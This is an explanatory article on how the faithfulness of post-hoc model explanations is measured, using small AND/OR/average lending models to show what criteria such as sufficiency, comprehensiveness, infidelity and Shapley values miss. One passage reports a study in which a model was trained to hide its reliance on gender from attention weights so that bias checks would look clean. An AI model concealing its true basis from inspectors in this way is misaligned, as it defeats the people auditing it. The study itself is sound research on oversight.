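# Faithfulness criteria for post-hoc explanations and what they fail to capture

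## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful to a model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It can be a list of important input features, a diagram of a few internal components, or a sentence in ordinary English. Faithfulness is how accurately such an account represents what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing. Researchers measure it with faithfulness criteria, which are formulas or procedures that score an explanation against the model. There are many such criteria, and they conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three well-known criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

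### Why people explain models after training

For the purposes of explanation, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), the score. The input is made up of features, such as the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan form. A classifier chooses among several classes, so the score is usually the probability it gives to the class it picked for the original input. That class stays fixed while the tester tries other inputs. If a network labels a photograph "dog", for example, the tester records its "dog" score for every other photograph in the test.

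Some models need no separate explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) observe in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that a person can follow a decision tree of modest depth from root to leaf and read off the conditions that led to the output. More generally, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. A deep network is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so people need a simpler approximation of it.

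The stand-in can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. Their explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same flawed collection, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

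Developers want explanations so that they can fix faults in a model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three different aims for people affected by a decision: to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what they could change to get a better result next time. United States law already requires a creditor who refuses a loan to send the applicant the "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring the reasons the model's decision was actually based on.

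### The forms an explanation can take

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), gives the example of a model that rates the review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive. An attribution explains the rating by giving each word a number for its contribution to the score. There are several ways to compute these numbers.

The oldest attribution method in wide use takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers, using one backward pass through the network to map the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. But a gradient gives the slope at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function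 of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference value that stands in for a feature when it counts as absent (an all-black image, say). The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

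IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which matches the change in output. Integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called additive completeness here to distinguish it from other uses of "completeness".

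Occlusion is a cruder method that needs no calculus. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and watched the classifier's output. A large drop in the output marks the covered region as important. Similarly, we can mask "great" in the film review and see how far the positive score falls.

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The linear model's weights are the attribution. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts with the model's average output, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages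 over every possible order. Each feature gets a single number, even when its effect depends on other features.

A rationale is a subset of the features, here perhaps "great" and "love", with no numbers attached. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models, describes rationales as snippets that support an output. People often make one by taking the few features with the highest attributions.

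Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, describe an input the model did not receive. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest one that flips the decision, and finding it does not require looking inside the model.

Identifying a circuit requires looking inside the model, because a circuit is a subset of a neural network's internal components and connections that a researcher proposes is responsible for a particular behaviour. An explanation can also be a written reason, such as "The words 'great' and 'love' show that the reviewer liked the film." One way to produce written reasons is to train an additional text generator on explanations that people wrote.

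### Convincing and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) start from that last design, a generator that learns from human explanations, when they argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for separating two qualities that the field had been conflating. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The generator learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing in its training ties its explanation to the computation behind the prediction. Both terms were already in use (the paper traces "faithful" in this sense to 1985), but later work mostly cites Jacovi and Goldberg's account of the distinction.

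Lyu and colleagues consider extreme cases of faithfulness and plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked users which features they would rely on and gave their answer back as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible, but it would have no connection to the model.

Many language models contain attention weights, numbers that set how much the model draws on each word, and people often display these to show which words mattered. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others (2020) trained a model to put as little attention as possible on "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. Anyone checking the attention weights for bias would have seen nothing alarming and might well have approved the model for use. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the same problem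 in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real basis for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because an obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

An explanation that looks wrong can also be faithful. Suppose an explanation of the film-review model highlights "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, but the model may instead have learned an accidental pattern in how its training data used "the" and "a". In that case, the explanation is accurate and the fault lies with the model.

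Whether an explanation helps people is worth measuring, but it does not show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were random.

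### The missing ground truth

An explanation usually cannot be compared with the model's true reasons, because nobody knows them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was right, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, there is no dataset of correct explanations to test against. Datasets such as ERASER contain rationales that human annotators marked, but agreement with those rationales shows what people consider good evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues treat it as a measure of plausibility. Agreement is especially unhelpful for judging faithfulness when the model makes a mistake, because the annotators marked evidence for the right answer rather than the model's answer.

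Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and intermediate value. Together these form a record of arithmetic, which a person still has to decide how to summarise. Even the question of how much a feature contributed has no answer until someone chooses what the feature's absence would look like. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from the need for such choices that no ground-truth attribution exists.

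A model's outputs alone do not show how it reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on an unstated assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a counterexample, since they all return the same sorted list but reach it by quite different steps. This seems to refute the assumption as a general rule. A test based only on outputs also cannot distinguish such programs, however many inputs it includes.

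When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their explanation method to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, it highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. Either the method was wrong or the network really had used the leaf. Altering the pixels and watching the score does not clearly show which, because the score may fall just because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the input, faults in the model, and faults in the explanation method.

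Every faithfulness criterion measures a proxy for faithfulness, such as how far the score drops when the rationale is removed, on the assumption that a faithful explanation would do well on it. That assumption may be a good one and still cover only part of what a reader means by faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues note that people can even disagree about what a rationale claims. One person may take it to mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, and another that those words would be enough by themselves. Researchers can work around the lack of ground truth by deliberately building a known dependence into a model, but success on such a model does not guarantee success on an ordinary one.

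### Three small models

Faithfulness is easier to examine in models whose workings are completely known. Three such models each compute a score from two features, a and b, which are either 0 or 1. AND gives 1 only when both features are 1, OR gives 1 when at least one of them is, and the third model gives their average, (a + b)/2.

| Input (a, b) | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
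| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). All three models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so they differ only in the two middle rows. For methods that need gradients, AND can be written as a × b and OR as a + b − a × b, which match the table and are also defined for values between 0 and 1.

Suppose a stands for a steady job, b stands for a clean repayment record, and a score of 1 means the lender approves the loan. An applicant with both gets a score of 1 from every model. If she loses her job, her score falls to 0 under AND and to 0.5 under the average, but stays at 1 under OR.

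Now suppose she is told, as an explanation of her original score, that only her repayment record counted. That is false of all three models. An explanation that the score depends only on her job and her repayment record would be true of all three, but she still wouldn't know whether losing her job would mean losing the loan.

An explanation can therefore fail by stating something false or by leaving something out. The second failure is the subject here. Some omission is unavoidable. Jacovi and Goldberg regard any explanation as an approximation, which by definition loses information, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Omission does harm when it removes something the reader needed, and a criterion that checks only whether the stated content is true will not detect this.

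## How is faithfulness turned into a formula?

Most faithfulness criteria test an explanation by changing the input, running the model again, and comparing the new score with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. They differ in which features they change and what counts as a good result.

### Keeping or removing a rationale

DeYoung and colleagues test a rationale R with two subtractions:

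sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

If the words in the rationale R support the prediction, the model should give that prediction almost as high a score when given only those words, so low sufficiency is better. The score should be much lower when those words are removed, so high comprehensiveness is better. In one example, a model answers a multiple-choice question with "Forest". Its confidence in that answer should stay about the same if every word outside the rationale is removed, but drop if the rationale itself is removed. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words that supposedly supported its answer.

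The three lending models show what these numbers don't measure. Each model receives the input (1, 1), and the rationale {a} names only the applicant's steady job. We remove a feature by setting it to 0, so keeping only a gives (1, 0) and removing a gives (0, 1).

| Model | Score with only a | Sufficiency | Score without a | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 (worst) | 0 | 1 (best) |
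| OR | 1 | 0 (best) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under OR, either the job or the repayment record alone is enough for the loan, so {a} and {b} both have perfect sufficiency. An applicant who hears only about her job will not learn that she could lose it and still get the loan. The comprehensiveness of 0 for {a} does show that the model has some other support for its answer, but not what it is.

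AND has the opposite gap. Its perfect comprehensiveness shows that she would lose the loan without her job, but not that she also needs a clean repayment record. For the average, both scores are middling even though {a} accounts for half of the output.

Reporting both numbers is clearly better than reporting one, but a rationale can still score perfectly on both without distinguishing the three models. The rationale {a, b} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1 under all of them.

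With attributions, someone also has to decide how many of the top-ranked features go into the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They score randomly ranked words for comparison, which helps in interpreting the other scores because random rankings do not get zero. On film reviews, random rankings averaged 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, while LIME averaged 0.187 and 0.093.

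### Removing features in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, apply the same idea to images at every cut-off. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from the most important to the least and plot the score as it falls. For the insertion curve, they begin with a blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. If t is the fraction of pixels removed or restored so far, then

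deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(x without its top fraction t) dt

insertion area = ∫₀¹ f(blurred x with its top fraction t restored) dt

A good ranking makes the model's score fall early under deletion and rise early under insertion, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better.

Suppose an attribution ranks a above b in the lending models, with 0 standing in for the blurred value. Under AND, the score is 0, 0, 1 as the features return and 1, 0, 0 as they disappear. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 for both curves. OR gives 0.75 for both, and the averaging model gives 0.5. Ranking b first would not change these areas, so they are the best the three models allow. Yet the ranking looks poor on insertion and good on deletion under AND, and the reverse under OR. Areas are therefore useful for comparing explanations of the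 same prediction, but not explanations of different models.

The replacement values also matter. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred image for insertion because patches on a plain background create sharp edges that the classifier may treat as evidence. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the deletion curve differently. It removes the least important features first and plots how far the output moves from its original value. This curve passes through the same partial images as the insertion curve, in reverse order. With the same replacement values, the two areas add up to 1 (to within one step of the curve), so the second area adds no information. In the original version, deletion leaves the low-ranked pixels in place and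 insertion restores the high-ranked ones, so they are separate tests.

Using either curve also means assuming that features have a single order of importance. The top features in a ranking can be the best set at every size only if the best pair includes the best single feature, the best trio includes the best pair, and so on. Møller and colleagues state this as an assumption. It can fail when two features are useful only together, because a third feature may be the best one alone and still not belong to the best pair.

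### Predicting how far the score will move

The deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the features, so an attribution's actual numbers go untested. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test them by treating an attribution φ as a forecast. Their criterion is infidelity:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is the change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results to give the predicted drop in the score. The rest of the inner bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so 0 is perfect.

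Which attributions have zero infidelity depends on how the tester draws I. If the tester removes one feature at a time, each removal under AND lowers the score by 1, so the attribution (1, 1) has zero infidelity. Under OR, neither removal changes the score, so the attribution with zero infidelity is (0, 0), which suggests that neither the job nor the repayment record mattered. If the tester always removes both features together, the score drops by 1 under every model, and any two numbers that sum to 1 have zero infidelity, including (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the repayment record.

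Suppose instead that the tester removes a, b or both with equal probability. The average model still has a perfect attribution, (0.5, 0.5). The best attribution is (2/3, 2/3) for AND and (1/3, 1/3) for OR, and both have an infidelity of 1/9. Neither model allows an infidelity of zero, because adding up separate contributions cannot reproduce the way these models combine a and b. A non-zero infidelity may therefore come from the model rather than the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) addresses this by reporting its own fidelity score alongside a measure of how nearly additive the model is. A low fidelity score on a nearly additive model points to a bad explanation, but on a strongly non-additive model every additive explanation would score badly.

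Yeh and colleagues also prove that several familiar methods are optimal for infidelity, each under a different choice of I. The gradient is optimal in the limit as the changes to single features approach zero. Occlusion is optimal if the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, and the Shapley values behind SHAP are optimal for a particular weighting of subsets. This result unifies the methods, but it also means that a tester who chooses how to perturb the input may already have chosen which method scores best.

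Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a looser test. They choose a subset size n, set random subsets S of that size to their baseline values, and calculate

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline))

Subsets whose removal lowers the score more should have larger attribution sums. A correlation of 1 between the sum and the drop in score is best. The tester usually samples subsets because there are too many to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

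Correlation is unaffected by scale and, with a fixed subset size, by adding the same constant to every attribution. If removing each of three features separately lowers the score by 3, 2 and 1, then with n = 1 the attributions (3, 2, 1), (300, 200, 100) and (1, 0, −1) all have a perfect correlation. The last wrongly gives the second feature no credit and the third negative credit. Infidelity with one-at-a-time removals would detect this error. Faithfulness correlation can't be computed for the lending models, because in each one removing a lowers the score as much as removing b, and a correlation requires variation.

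### Comparing inputs that share an explanation

All of these criteria modify one input and look at what happens to its score. Dasgupta and colleagues leave the inputs as they are and compare predictions across them. They treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that the model labels as savannah. Let e(x) be the explanation of x, and draw another input x′ from the population on which people will use the model. Their two measures are

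consistency = P(x′ has the same predicted label as x, given that e(x′) = e(x))

scope sufficiency = P(x′ has the same predicted label as x, given that e(x) is true of x′)

They call the second measure "sufficiency", but it is a probability for which higher is better, so here it is called "scope sufficiency". For consistency, two photographs with the explanation "contains a zebra" should get the same label. Scope sufficiency is stricter because it includes every photograph that contains a zebra in the comparison, even one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

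Suppose the explanation of a loan approval is "has a steady job", and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The OR model approves everyone with a job, so scope sufficiency is 1. The AND model approves only half of them, so scope sufficiency is 0.5. But if 90% of applicants with jobs also had clean records, the figure for AND would rise to 0.9 with no change to the model or the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar dependence on the population when they split a census dataset into two groups. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules such as "no capital gains and at most nine years of education", was the most consistent in one group, and SHAP was in the other.

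Consistency measures how well someone could guess the label from the explanation alone, which is a fairly weak requirement. SHAP meets it perfectly because its attributions always sum to the output minus a constant, so identical attributions imply identical outputs. This holds even if SHAP divides the credit among the features badly.

These measures are also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. On film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer that highlights every word. By definition it scores 1 on both measures, since two reviews with exactly the same words get the same label. But no explanation occurred twice in the sample, so the estimates were 0. For the same reason, SHAP's estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02, despite the proof. Rounding its attributions coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95, but the explanation being tested was then less detailed.

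### Three choices behind every criterion

Shanklin and colleagues show that many criteria fit one template. The tester first picks a set of comparisons, meaning altered inputs x′ to set beside x. A rule then judges the model's response in each comparison, and an aggregation step turns the judgements into a single number:

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the judging rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of random changes, ℓ is the negative squared gap between the predicted and actual drops, so higher is better, and 𝒜 is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They sort the eight into three families.

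| Family | Criterion | Altered input | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | x after a random change | Actual drop matches predicted drop | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | x with a random subset at baseline | Larger drops go with larger attribution sums | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | Large drop | One comparison |
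| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | x with top-ranked regions replaced in turn | Large drop | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | x with noise in top-ranked features | Large change, up or down | Mean |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | x with only the rationale | High score | One comparison |
| Retained support | Insertion area | Blurred x with top-ranked pixels restored | High score | Mean |
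| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | x with noise in the other features | Little change | Mean |

In the correspondence family, an attribution's numbers should match or track the changes in the score. In the dependence family, disturbing the features that the explanation picks out should move the score. In the retained-support family, the score should hold up when those features are kept and the others are disturbed. For the lending models, the rationale {a} does well on dependence and badly on retained support under AND, and the reverse under OR.

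Criteria in the same family can still conflict. If adding noise to the top-ranked features raises the score, that is a success under the prediction gap but a failure under a test that requires a drop. The template covers only criteria that query a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model after deleting features.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove their result about opposite rankings with an example that has four features, all equal to 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and a full score of 20. (Dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking.) Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

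U, V and W are three alternative attributions for the score. Infidelity is computed by removing one feature at a time, while the other two criteria use each attribution's top two features as the rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
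| V = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| W = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different attribution first, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. U exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But feature 1, the most damaging one to remove, is almost useless when only feature 2 accompanies it, and keeping just those two leaves a score of only 1. W has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves that same weak pair. The criteria disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

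The proof shows only that reversals are possible, but published results suggest that they also occur in practice. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by simple gradients and by attention weights on seven datasets. On five of them, gradients had better average comprehensiveness and attention had better average sufficiency, although some of the gaps were tiny. In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, the rankings from two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with those from the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports moderate correlations between its own metric and two others. When the metrics ranked four methods for the same model and data, the average rank correlation was about 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity.

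### Is there one kind of faithfulness or several?

The criteria define different quantities. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that they are all noisy measurements of a single quantity, and the small models support this. Under AND, the sufficiency of 1 and the comprehensiveness of 1 are both exact, so more data or computing would not make the two criteria agree. Some choices could still count as measurement error in a particular setting, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of baseline may be one of them.

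Shanklin and colleagues argue that their eight criteria all share one standard, which is whether a claim about the model agrees with its scores on the chosen comparisons. They therefore also reject the reading that researchers hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. If that reading were right, researchers would disagree about which facts about a model an explanation has to match. One camp might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another might only require the score to fall when the explained features are removed.

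This reply is less convincing than the first, because the template only covers criteria that use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation. It would exclude a test of the model's internal computation, so the agreement partly reflects which criteria they included. But they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and it seems right for those.

Their own view is that faithfulness is one requirement that is incompletely specified. An explanation has to make an accurate claim about the model, but its form does not determine what that claim is. Attributions are as open to interpretation as rationales are, since an attribution could be a forecast of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking out the top few. V's numbers are a poor forecast, for example, but its top two features retain more of the score than U's or W's. On this view, a developer or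 a lender with two conflicting scores should first decide what they are using the explanation to claim, and then choose the comparisons, judging rule and aggregation that test that claim, rather than look for one true metric.

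## How do a method's assumptions decide what its explanation leaves out?

Many explanation methods are limited to explanations of a fixed form and select the one that scores best on some criterion. Even the best-scoring explanation can lack information the reader needs, because no explanation of that form can include it.

### One number for each feature

SHAP's attributions are Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. The lending models have two features, which can be added to the baseline (0, 0) in only two orders, so each feature's value is the average of the rise in the score when it is added first and the rise when it is added second.

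| Model | Rise when a comes first | Rise when a comes second | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models get the attribution (0.5, 0.5). These values sum to 1, the full difference from the baseline, so they satisfy additive completeness exactly. Yet removing a lowers the score to 0 under AND and leaves it at 1 under OR. An applicant who learns that her job and her repayment record each contributed half of her score still can't tell whether she would get the loan if she lost her job.

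Integrated gradients give the same answer. Any method must give this answer if its attributions sum to 1 and it gives equal credit to features that play identical roles.

Infidelity does detect a problem if the tester again removes a, b or both with equal probability. The attribution (0.5, 0.5) predicts a drop of 0.5 for either feature and 1 for both. Under AND the actual drops are 1, 1 and 1, so the infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 1/6. Under OR they are 0, 0 and 1, which also gives 1/6. The averaging model scores 0. The score therefore shows that an additive explanation misfits AND and OR, but not which interaction the explanation leaves out. When one feature is removed, the attribution predicts too small a drop under AND and too large a drop under OR, but squaring the errors removes their sign.

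The attributions with the lowest infidelity for these removals were (2/3, 2/3) for AND and (1/3, 1/3) for OR. They differ between the models, but they sum to 4/3 and 2/3, so they violate additive completeness. SHAP prioritises completeness. Sarpong and Commey explain that its weighting puts infinite weight on the case where every feature is absent, which forces the total to be exact. By that standard, (0.5, 0.5) is the best possible attribution for all three models.

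An additive attribution can leave out more when a model has more features. With 20 features, it has 20 numbers to describe over a million combinations of present and absent features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studied models built from products of features, such as a × b, and added up an attribution's errors over every subset of features. It found that even the smallest achievable total grew exponentially with the number of features. But the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the average error can stay small. If 100 features are joined by AND, giving each of them 0.02 predicts the drop from deleting a random subset to within about 0.08 on average, although the attributions then sum to 2 instead of 1.

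### Stating the interactions

The obvious reply is to let the explanation mention combinations of features. For two features, the interaction is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such values, describe a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The complete explanations of the lending models are then

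| Model | Term for a | Term for b | Term for a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding up the terms whose features are all present reproduces every score from all three models, so the applicant could now work out what losing her job would do to her score.

Words often express something together that they don't express separately. *SPEX* (2025) gives the example of "never" and "fails", which express praise when they appear together. An additive method assigns each word a positive attribution, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

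An exact explanation can be very long, because it may need a term for every subset of features. For 20 features, that is over a million terms. Stopping at pairs brings the number down to 210, but a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and almost 4.5 million triples. *Faith-Shap* (2022) lets the user trade accuracy for length by setting the size of the largest combination allowed. It then finds the terms that best approximate the model over all subsets, subject to extended versions of Shapley's axioms. A limit of one feature gives the ordinary Shapley values, which are the shortest of these explanations, and raising the limit to the total number of features gives an exact one.

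Most of the possible terms may be close to zero, and if they are, an explanation can leave them out with little loss of faithfulness. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random parts of an input, records the model's outputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict those outputs, and extracts the largest terms from the trees. On four datasets, its explanations predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% more faithfully than an additive linear fit. The additive fit stopped improving with more masks, which suggests that it was limited by its form rather than by a shortage of data.

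About 200 terms were enough for film reviews of 256 to 512 words. That is no longer than a list that scores every word, but it is much harder to read because a term can involve several words, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of them is present. The terms can be converted into more familiar interaction values, but 200 of them would still be too many for most loan applicants to work through.

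### Which nearby inputs count

An attribution also has to fit the model over some set of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all approximate the model f around an input x₀ with a simpler model g, in practice a linear one. Each method picks

g* = the g in 𝒢 that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from 𝒵

Here 𝒢 is the class of simple models and ξ is a random change to x₀. The distribution 𝒵 defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures the gap between f and g. Six of the eight methods compare as follows.

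| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus vanishingly small noise | Slope of f |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus larger noise | Slope of f |
| Integrated gradients | Points between a zero baseline and x₀ | Slope of f |
| LIME | x₀ with random features removed, favouring close copies | Output of f |
| SHAP | x₀ with random features removed, under Shapley's weights | Output of f |
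| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature removed | Change in output |

They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. In it, d(f, 𝒢) is the smallest worst-case loss, over all inputs, that any simple model g in 𝒢 can achieve when approximating f. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x₀, then x₀ has another neighbourhood where the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, 𝒢), however small ε is.

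To prove this, we can take the new neighbourhood to be the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* fits f worst. The line contains the worst error of g*, which is at least d(f, 𝒢), the smallest worst error that any g in the class can have.

The model f(x) = x² has a gradient of 2 at x = 1, and its tangent there is the line 2x − 1. At x = 0.9 the tangent gives 0.8 and the model gives 0.81, an error of 0.01. At x = −1 the tangent gives −3 and the model gives 1, an error of 4. A least-squares line fitted to the whole range from −1 to 1 is flat at 1/3. Its slope of 0 suggests that x has no effect, and it misses by 2/3 at x = 1, the input we wanted to explain. Each line is the best for its own neighbourhood, but neither shows that the output falls to 0 and rises again as x goes from −1 to 1.

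The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. That neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody cares about, and if f is linear then d(f, 𝒢) is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. But Han and colleagues also found the pattern in practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data about countries, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. The methods that did best were those built from the same kind of change as the test: LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients when features were set to zero, and gradients and SmoothGrad when noise was added.

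Removing a feature can also miss how the output changes between the feature's actual value and its baseline. If f(x) = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so occlusion gives x no credit, even though the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5.

### What the baseline compares

Integrated gradients and SHAP divide up the difference between the input's score and a baseline score, so changing the baseline changes what they explain. Suppose we compare the applicant with someone who has a steady job but no clean repayment record, which makes the baseline (1, 0). Integrated gradients then give (0, 1) for AND, (0, 0) for OR and (0, 0.5) for the average. Sarpong and Commey use the AND case to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

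The new baseline separates the three models, which (0, 0) did not. But it gives the job no credit under any of them, because the job is already at its baseline value. This is true even for AND, where she would not get the loan without the job. Similarly, an all-black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even if the network recognised a black cat by them.

Lenders face this choice when they explain refusals. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap in their scores among groups of related features, and reports the groups that contribute most as the reasons for refusal. The official commentary on the US rules requires no particular method, but its two examples use different comparisons. One compares the applicant with the average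 of applicants who just passed, and the other with the average of all applicants. If an applicant earns $40,000, and average income is $40,000 among those who just passed and $60,000 among all applicants, her income could be a main reason under the second comparison but not the first.

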